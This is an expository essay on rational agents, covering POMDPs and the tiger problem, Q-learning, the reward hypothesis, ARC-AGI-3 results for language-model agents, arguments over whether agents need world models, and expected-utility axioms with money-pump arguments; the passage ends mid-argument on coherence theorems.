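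A correctly calculated belief state contains everything in the agent's past that bears on the current state. The agent can therefore discard its history and choose actions with a policy that maps belief states to actions. Calculating the belief state takes a lot of computation in large environments, so programs often approximate it with a sample of possible states. Even so, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists applications in robot navigation, medical treatment planning, spoken dialogue systems and the control of invasive species.

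What an agent learns depends on how accurately it remembers its percepts. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent whose memories of past percepts fade or change. The agent applies Bayes' rule to what it remembers, then acts as well as it can on the resulting belief. To an observer who knows the facts, it looks irrational, like somebody searching unlikely rooms for a mislaid phone. An assistant that understood that the error was in the agent's memory could offer a reminder instead of taking over.

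### When information is worth buying

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

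With no evidence, opening a door has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If the agent hears a growl on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, and the expected value of opening the right-hand door rises to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, which makes the expected value of opening the right-hand door positive.

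| Growls heard, all on the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door, before listening costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| One | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Three | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Information is worth gathering when it can change what the agent does and the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for gathering it. In a variation where the agent can walk away with zero reward, a single growl is worthless, because opening a door would still lose on average and the agent would walk away whether or not it heard the growl. Two growls agree about 74.5% of the time, and opening a door then has an expected reward of 6.7. Listening twice therefore adds about 5 to the expected reward, which exceeds the penalty of 2. An agent that evaluated each growl on its own would never start listening, so it has to consider what it could learn from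 later growls as well.

In the original problem, the best policy for an agent that plays indefinitely is to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, and then open the other door. Growls on opposite sides cancel out, so this takes about 2.7 listens on average. The agent earns an average reward of about 4.0 per door after subtracting the penalty for listening. Waiting for a lead of three raises the reward to about 5.2 per door but takes about 4.2 listens, which delays the next door. Counting the step on which it opens the door, the agent earns 1.08 per step with a lead of two and 0.98 with a lead of three. An agent with only one door to open and no reason to hurry should wait for a lead of three.

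An agent needs more observations before acting when those observations are less reliable. If listening is only 65% accurate, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should keep listening until it has heard one answer five more times than the other.

A program can follow the best policy with just a counter that goes up for a growl on the left and down for one on the right, without storing any probabilities. It needs the counter because an agent that remembers only its last percept can never be more than 85% sure which door hides the tiger. At that level of certainty, opening a door always has an average reward of −6.5 or lower, so the best such an agent can do is listen forever, for a reward of −1 per step.

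Listening in this problem is unusual because its only effect is to provide information. A robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and one that drives into a dead end also learns something from the crash. A POMDP scores every action, including those that gather information, by the reward it brings and the belief state it leads to. Looking before crossing a road is therefore rational without a separate rule in favour of looking.

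### Learning when the rules are unknown

The agent in the tiger problem starts with a complete and correct model of its world, including the accuracy of its hearing. Often nobody has such a model to give it. An agent that relies on its designer's assumptions also fails when those assumptions stop being true. Russell and Norvig's example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. They call an agent autonomous to the extent that its behaviour depends on its own experience.

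Reinforcement learning offers a way to act well without being told T or R. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action. This is its estimate of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. Each time it acts, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*, it adjusts the estimate:

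Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The expression in brackets is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected. The learning rate α determines how far the agent moves its estimate towards the new figure.

Suppose a traveller's estimate for taking the bus from home is 60, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The fare counts as a reward of −2. The bus arrives on time, and the best action at the station has an estimated value of 80. The new figure is −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70, which is 10 more than expected, so the estimate rises to 61. If the bus had arrived late and the best action from an empty platform had an estimated value of 20, the new figure would have been 16 and the estimate would have fallen to 55.6. Over many journeys, the estimate reflects how often the bus is late, although the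 traveller never calculates a probability.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α at a suitable rate. The proof assumes the agent can see the state. An agent that instead learns values for its latest percept is like the tiger agent without a counter, which cannot learn to open a door at the right time however much it practices.

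The need to keep trying every action conflicts with the aim of doing well. An agent exploits when it takes the action that currently looks best, and explores when it tries another to learn more. Suppose the traveller thinks it equally likely that the bus is late one time in five or one time in ten. On the figures used earlier, the bus is worth 84 or 92, an average of 88, and the taxi is worth 88.4, so the taxi is the better choice for a single journey. But a traveller who always takes the taxi never learns how often the bus is late, and if it is in fact late only one time in ten, the traveller loses 3.6 on every journey.

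Trying the bus once has an expected value only 0.4 lower than taking the taxi. One punctual journey raises the bus's value to about 88.2, still below the taxi's, and two in a row raise it to about 88.5, just above the taxi's. As with the growls, the first piece of evidence is useful only because more may follow. Exploration is therefore worth more to someone who will make the journey many times.

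In principle, an agent could treat the unknown rules as part of the hidden state and solve the resulting POMDP to determine how much to explore. This usually takes far too much computation, so practical systems use simpler methods. A common one takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action in, say, one case out of twenty. Random exploration is wasteful when there are many actions and dangerous when some of them are like opening the tiger's door.

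### Whether reward can express every goal

Reinforcement learning requires someone to express the goal as a reward at each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward.

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further and proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. For example, a squirrel that only has to avoid hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. On this view, nobody has to design those abilities separately, because an agent that lacked them would get less reward. The argument is most convincing as an explanation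 of what the abilities are for. It is less useful for building an agent, and the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number is unsuitable for representing many goals. An agent may have to balance several aims whose relative importance changes, so they recommend keeping a separate reward for each. They also consider this safer, because an agent that maximises one number has no reason to forgo a gain on one aim that seriously harms another. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that an agent must compare its options to act, and that these comparisons can supply the single number. This works only if the comparisons are consistent, and the dispute is partly about whether an agent's comparisons must be consistent.

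Some clear goals cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action. Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both, whether left or right, and its reward depends only on the junction and the turn. Turning left twice and turning right twice must each earn more than either mixed route. But the two matching routes together contain one left and one right turn at each junction, and so do the two mixed routes, so each pair earns the same total. No choice of rewards can therefore make both matching routes better than both mixed ones. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that such tasks exist. The difficulty disappears if the robot's state includes its first turn, because the reward for the second turn can then depend on the first.

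Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories. A reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth concerns time, and in terms of a utility *u* over histories it amounts to

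u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here A and B are two possible futures, and (t, A) is the future A with the step *t* added in front. Adding the same first step to both futures may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it must not reverse their order. The delivery robot violates this condition because turning left is better than turning right if it has just turned left, but worse if it has just turned right.

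The reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet all five conditions. A designer can often make a goal meet the fifth condition by giving the agent more memory. More memory does not help with the person who can't rank democracy with poverty against security without political freedom, because those preferences fail one of the other four conditions.

### How language-model agents adapt

Training changes a language model's weights, and developers increasingly train models with rewards for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a loop in which a model invents tasks, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, a test may contain little that the model hasn't practised. The foundation suspects that this happened, by design or by accident, with its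 own earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in a grid, although the prompt never mentioned colours.

After training, a model can still adapt through its context, the text it processes when it produces a reply, which may include the results of its earlier actions. This is much faster than training, and a single surprising result may be enough to change the model's behavior. But the context has a limited length, and the model loses whatever drops out of it. Some systems use compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

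An agent can store notes in files so that they remain available when its context fills up and it has to start a new one. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar games by testing a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The test games don't change its weights, though one version used weights that reinforcement learning had improved beforehand. The files serve much the same purpose as a belief state, but they aren't guaranteed to contain everything relevant. If the agent records a false rule, it may keep acting in ways that would be sensible if the rule were true, like the forgetful agent of Zhu and colleagues.

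### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently an agent learns in an environment it has never seen. Each environment is a small game with several levels. The agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

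For each completed level, the agent's score is the square of the ratio between the human baseline's action count and its own, up to a cap. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completes only the first three of five can score at most 40%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only actions that affect the game count.

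The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the environments. This means at least two of about ten testers completed each one, not that a typical person completes them all. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

At first, systematic exploration worked better than language models on ARC-AGI-3. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) built an agent that kept a map of the game states it had visited and the actions it had yet to try in each. Without learning in the usual sense, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in the preview games, far more than the language-model agents of the time. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report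 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was still only 7.78% in July.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the standard setup in September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest results, from December.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
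| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. With little reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. The weights and the games were the same, so most of the shortfall must come from losing track of what it had worked out rather than from being unable to work it out. OpenAI had seen a smaller effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning.

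GPT-6 Astra built an explicit model of its world that people could read. One of its notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the time and the player's position, load and direction. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to represent each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

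On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more trial and error than people even when they succeeded. Computation for the run that scored 99.9% cost around $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game plus bonuses. People would still have been well ahead in September on a performance measure that included money. Frieder's agent is much cheaper to run. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics card in nine hours.

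Scores are harder to interpret for agents built specially for the benchmark, because they partly reflect the designers' work. When the foundation tested one such system with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore excludes systems prepared for the test from its official results. The adapted setup is less open to this objection, since it uses general features that OpenAI also offers in its ordinary products.

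An agent in ARC-AGI-3 starts without knowing the rules, but it doesn't face most of the other difficulties. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also don't change while the agent thinks. A failed experiment leads at most to some extra actions and lost progress, whereas in the tiger problem the penalty for opening one wrong door cancels the reward for opening ten correct ones.

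## Whether competent action requires thought inside the agent

GPT-6 Astra did well at ARC-AGI-3 by building a model of each game and using it to work out its moves. The definition of a rational agent requires neither step, because only the actions count. In the 1980s, several researchers built machines to show how much an agent can do without plans or an internal picture of the world. Later mathematical results support the view that competent action does require thought inside the agent, though mainly for agents that can pursue many different goals or cope with many changes in their surroundings.

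### Brooks's layered robots

Many early mobile robots built a model of their surroundings from sensor data, planned a route through the model and then moved. This was slow, and the plan could fail if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. Rodney Brooks proposed doing without the central model. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* argues that the world is its own best model, since a robot can find out where the chair is by looking.

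Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and ran all the time. In an early robot called Allen, the bottom layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and the top one made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one didn't depend on it, so Brooks could test each layer on the real robot before adding another. A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the laboratory's offices. Its wheels stopped when a can was in front of it, and the arm's controller detected this and started to reach, without a command from a central program.

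Brooks himself asked how many layers a designer could add before their interactions became too complex. Robots of this kind are also hard to redirect. Herbert's goal was implicit in its wiring, so nobody could send it to fetch a stapler without building new layers. Toto, which Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory, could return to a landmark on request, but it had to store a map of the landmarks it had passed. That map contradicts Brooks less than his title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later protest that he had rejected only traditional representation schemes and explicit goals, and that a robot could have "partial models of the world".

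### Pengi and the counting argument

Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar case with the video game Pengo. Spector's *Situated Activity* describes the game: the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) presents a program that plays the game without an explicit model of it. The program identifies things by their current role, such as the bee that is chasing the penguin, rather than keeping a list of every bee and its position. One rule therefore covers any bee that is chasing the penguin.

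Matthew Ginsberg objected that storing a response for every situation needs far too much memory. An agent with 100 on-off sensors can receive 2¹⁰⁰ readings, or about 10³⁰. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this calculation applies only to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a program can use. Pengi also keeps some information in its visual system from one moment to the next, so it can respond differently to the same reading.

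Chapman supported this with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has only 152 logic gates, and its visual system keeps track of five marked places. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying, finds another block with the same letter, clears away anything on top of that block and puts it in place. Then it moves up to the next letter. It doesn't need to record which blocks it clears away or where the other blocks are.

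The demonstration is easier than it looks because Blockhead read the positions and letters directly from the simulation, which avoided most of the work of seeing, and because everything it needed was in view. If somebody had put a block in a closed box, Blockhead would have needed a memory of where it went. Chapman acknowledged that Pengi worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't cope with some new situations. He also accepted that many tasks require people to make and use plans.

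### Block's table of conversations

The extreme case of acting without thinking is a complete lookup table, which lists the agent function entry by entry. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, chooses one at random and prints its next line. The machine can converse sensibly on any subject, but Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

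Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers the trick will stop regarding his play as evidence of talent. Block would still count Martians as intelligent if their mental processes were quite different from ours. He rules out only certain kinds of process, including the machine's.

Nobody could build a useful table of this sort even for a fairly simple agent. If an agent can receive ten different percepts, there are ten histories of one step, 100 of two steps and 10²⁰ of twenty steps. A table of all histories up to twenty steps needs about 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries, and a machine that filled in a billion entries per second would take about 3,500 years to complete it. For an hour's conversation, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 turns, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations,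 far more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

A table listing an action for every possible history would be too large for a real machine, so an agent that copes with long and varied histories must use something much more compact, though it may still be very simple. In the tiger problem, a table covering every sequence of up to twenty growls has about two million entries, but a counter with five values gives the same actions. A circuit like Blockhead's could therefore still replace the table.

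Block's argument about the concept of intelligence holds even if nobody could build the machine he imagined. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. A defender of the definition could add that an intelligent system must avoid an explosion in the amount of computation. Block answers that this requirement makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system, which is what he set out to show.

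Other philosophers reject the example. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its internal processes. If so, Block hasn't found two systems that behave equally well but differ in intelligence. But his argument is hard to avoid for anyone who equates intelligence with rational action, because if the programmers choose the best reply in every case, the machine is perfectly rational by any standard based only on its actions.

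### The good-regulator theorem

Other researchers have tried to prove that successful agents must contain models. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that varies at random, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They call regulation successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

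H(Z) = −Σ P(z) × log₂ P(z)

Here *z* runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot. The regulator keeps a room at 20 degrees in mild and hot weather, but in cold weather it is equally likely to set the room to 20 or 25 degrees. The room is at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 25 with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. A regulator that always kept the room at 20 degrees would reduce the entropy to zero. The numbers come from an example in Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

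Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators makes one fixed response to each state of the system. If a regulator's random choices lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can always lower the entropy of the outcomes by settling on the one that is more likely overall. If the choices lead to the same outcome, the randomness is unnecessary. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model, and conclude that a successful brain must model its environment.

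That conclusion is much stronger than the proof. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, and it counts any fixed rule for responding to that state as a model. A device that copied its input to its output would qualify, and so would one that did the same thing in every state, if that were the best policy. One reader of Harwood's explanation objected that the theorem's diagram doesn't describe an ordinary thermostat, which measures the room and not the weather. Conant and Ashby had considered such devices and thought them inferior because they react only after something has gone wrong.

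Wentworth proves a more useful version, in which an agent receives some information now and more later, and the later information determines which decision it faces. The agent must decide as well as possible while storing as little as it can. If the possible decisions are varied enough, it has to store something equivalent to its belief state about the system. The counter in the tiger problem would be equivalent in this way, because each of its values corresponds to one probability that the tiger is on the left.

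### General agents and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement of perfect performance. Its environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed rules. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

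The agent receives a goal as well as its percepts. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or may offer a choice between two such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent also has a maximum failure rate, δ. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability *p*, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ) × *p*. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

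√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An observer can estimate how often an agent's action succeeds by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot must try to move east 100 times, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. It can aim for at most *r* successes or for more than *r*. When *r* is 89, the probability of more than 89 successes is 0.58, so a perfect agent chooses that goal. When *r* is 90, the probability of at most 90 successes is 0.55, so the agent switches. From the value of *r* at which it switches, the observer can infer that the success rate is about 0.9. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 might not switch until *r* is 91, because at 90 the two goals are almost equally likely.

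Deeper goals make the estimate more precise, even if the agent often fails. For a transition with probability 0.9, the theorem gives these limits on the error:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.424 | 0.134 | 0.042 |

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be very competent overall but know almost nothing about a rare accident.

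The theorem also has an exception for short-sighted agents. If every goal must be achieved by the next action, the agent only has to choose the action most likely to succeed. The same choice is correct whether the two best actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time or 60% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite about the transition probabilities can be inferred from even perfect performance on such goals.

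Brooks's robots and Pengi fall outside the theorem for a different reason, since nobody can give them new goals, so the result doesn't show that they had models. But it counts against Brooks's hope that designers could reach general intelligence the same way. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent without an explicit model cannot avoid the difficulty of learning one, because any agent general enough to meet their conditions will have learned one implicitly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't observe completely.

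In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what influences what. This is more than an agent needs to pursue new goals in a fixed environment. For example, an agent can plan well knowing only that low air pressure and a low barometer reading occur together. If somebody turns the barometer's needle by hand, the agent also has to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the reverse.

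### Testing trained networks

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators and learned simulators as well as models that predict the effects of actions. A network may therefore have a world model in one sense but not in another.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however much they trained it, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, although the test environment was far simpler than a kitchen or a street.

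Another way to test a network is to look for a model in its internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Thomas Bush and colleagues, did this with a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network's designers hadn't given it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The researchers could read from its activity where it was going to push the boxes, and they changed its behaviour by altering that activity. This is better evidence of planning than good play alone. But researchers usually train a second program to read the activity, and Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the second program.

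Other networks predict well without a coherent model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained networks on taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from their output included streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions followed nonsensical laws that differed between samples of data, rather than Newton's law of gravity.

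These failures are consistent with the theorems. The taxi networks did well on ordinary journeys in an unchanged city, which is much less than either theorem assumes, and they failed when the city changed. The orbit network chose no actions. Good performance on unfamiliar goals or after a change is therefore much stronger evidence of a usable model than good performance on familiar tasks, which is weak evidence.

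Language-model agents now provide some of that stronger evidence, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But an agent can build a good model of one game without starting from a general one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that there is still no general-purpose world model for the text-based environments where such agents work, and that researchers have concentrated on choosing actions and neglected predicting their results. It proposes training language models to simulate these environments, either as separate systems or as part of the agent.

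### From information to thought

Even where the theorems apply, they do not show that the agent thinks. Richens and colleagues say that their result shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A version of Block's table with an entry for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover accurate probabilities from the machine's answers, even though it only looks the answers up. At Newell's knowledge level, an observer could reasonably credit this machine with knowledge of its world, but that would not mean it thinks.

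A lookup table that covered deep goals would be too large for machines that people can build. The test environment with 20 states and 5 actions has only 2,000 transition probabilities, but it has about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences of 50 states, and a table would also need separate entries for each goal. An agent that handled deep goals there on ordinary hardware would have to calculate its actions from something far smaller, which would have to contain the information in a world model.

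An agent that acts competently might simulate possible futures one by one, as a planner does, or it might use shortcuts that give the same answers without representing any future state. Both can produce the same behavior, so researchers have to look inside a machine to learn which it uses, as Bush and colleagues did with a Sokoban-playing network.

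## Expected utility and the disputes over its axioms

The examples so far have scored choices by expected utility. The traveller took the taxi because its expected utility was higher, at 88.4 against 84. But it isn't obvious that a rational agent must rank gambles by their average utility. A cautious traveller might care more about the worst outcome, and another might be unable to put numbers on the outcomes. The usual defence is that any agent whose preferences meet a few modest conditions ranks its options by expected utility, even if it does no arithmetic.

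### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave these conditions, or axioms, in the 1940s. They apply to preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y that it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y gives X with probability p and otherwise Y. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four axioms in this form:

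- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. There are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, for which pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change their order. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p above 0 and below 1.

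The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U for which X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The preferences determine U except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The traveller's choice shows how the proof works. The best of the four outcomes is catching the train by bus and the worst is missing it by taxi, so these have utilities of 1 and 0. The four axioms guarantee that catching the train by taxi is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. On the earlier figures, that gamble has a 0.889 chance of the best outcome, so catching the train by taxi has a utility of 0.889. Missing it by bus has a utility of 0.111. Independence lets the traveller replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble. The taxi then gives a 0.98 × 0.889 = 0.871 chance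 of the best outcome, and the bus gives a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.822 chance. The taxi is better because it gives the larger chance of the best outcome.

The utilities in this argument come from the traveller's preferences, so the theorem doesn't determine what an agent should want. It is compatible with caution about money, since someone who gains less utility from each extra dollar will turn down fair bets. The axioms apply to preferences at one moment, so an agent that wants something different tomorrow hasn't violated them.

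Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from preferences between acts, without a record of how often events occur. Each act has a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. For example, if a traveller would rather win $100 on a bus being late than on a coin landing heads, the traveller treats lateness as more likely than heads. Comparisons with longer series of coin tosses narrow the probability down to a single number. Savage proved that preferences meeting a somewhat longer list of axioms determine both a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. One of those axioms, the sure-thing principle, is related to the independence axiom and holds that states in which two acts have the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them.

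The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists four challenges: infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Most are objections to particular axioms.

### Money pumps and transitivity

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms by trying to show that anyone who violates them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The book opens with an academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each higher rank is worth giving up $500. But the academic also prefers assistant to full, because two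 ranks are not worth giving up $1,000. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change to a preferred contract. The academic starts as a full professor, pays to become an assistant professor, pays again to become an associate professor and pays a third time to return to the original contract, $60 poorer.

An academic who knew the dean's plan could escape by thinking ahead. Accepting the second offer would lead to accepting the third, and so to the original contract at a loss. The academic prefers to remain an assistant professor, and would stop after one trade. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers, and the dean announces them all at the start:

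1. The academic can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the matter.
2. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate professorship in exchange.
3. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers the assistant professorship in exchange, and there are no more offers.

At the last step, the academic would accept. The choice at step 2 is therefore between associate and assistant, and the academic would choose associate. The choice at step 1 is then between associate and a full professorship that costs $20, so the academic pays. The academic could have kept the same post without paying by refusing all three offers.

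The argument assumes that the academic knows every offer in advance, correctly predicts their own later choices, considers only the options still open at each step, and would pay at least a small amount for an option they strictly prefer. It also assumes that knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational, and that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to do so in some possible situation, even one that never arises. This last assumption is reasonable in a theory of what rationality requires but less useful for predicting how machines will behave, because an agent that never meets such a dean loses nothing by having cyclic preferences.

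Transitivity also applies to indifference. Someone may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, yet prefer three lumps to one. This person has no cycle of strict preferences, so the dean's scheme doesn't work directly. Gustafsson makes some of the options slightly worse, which should break any real tie, and gets a cycle of strict preferences that the dean could exploit.

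### Completeness and the coherence theorems

A cycle of preferences looks like a mistake, but a gap in preferences often doesn't. Thornley gives the example of someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, they have a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out. Having to pick one doesn't remove the gap, since a person can pick arbitrarily.

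Completeness became important in AI safety because of an argument about advanced machines. A dominated strategy is one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. The argument runs:

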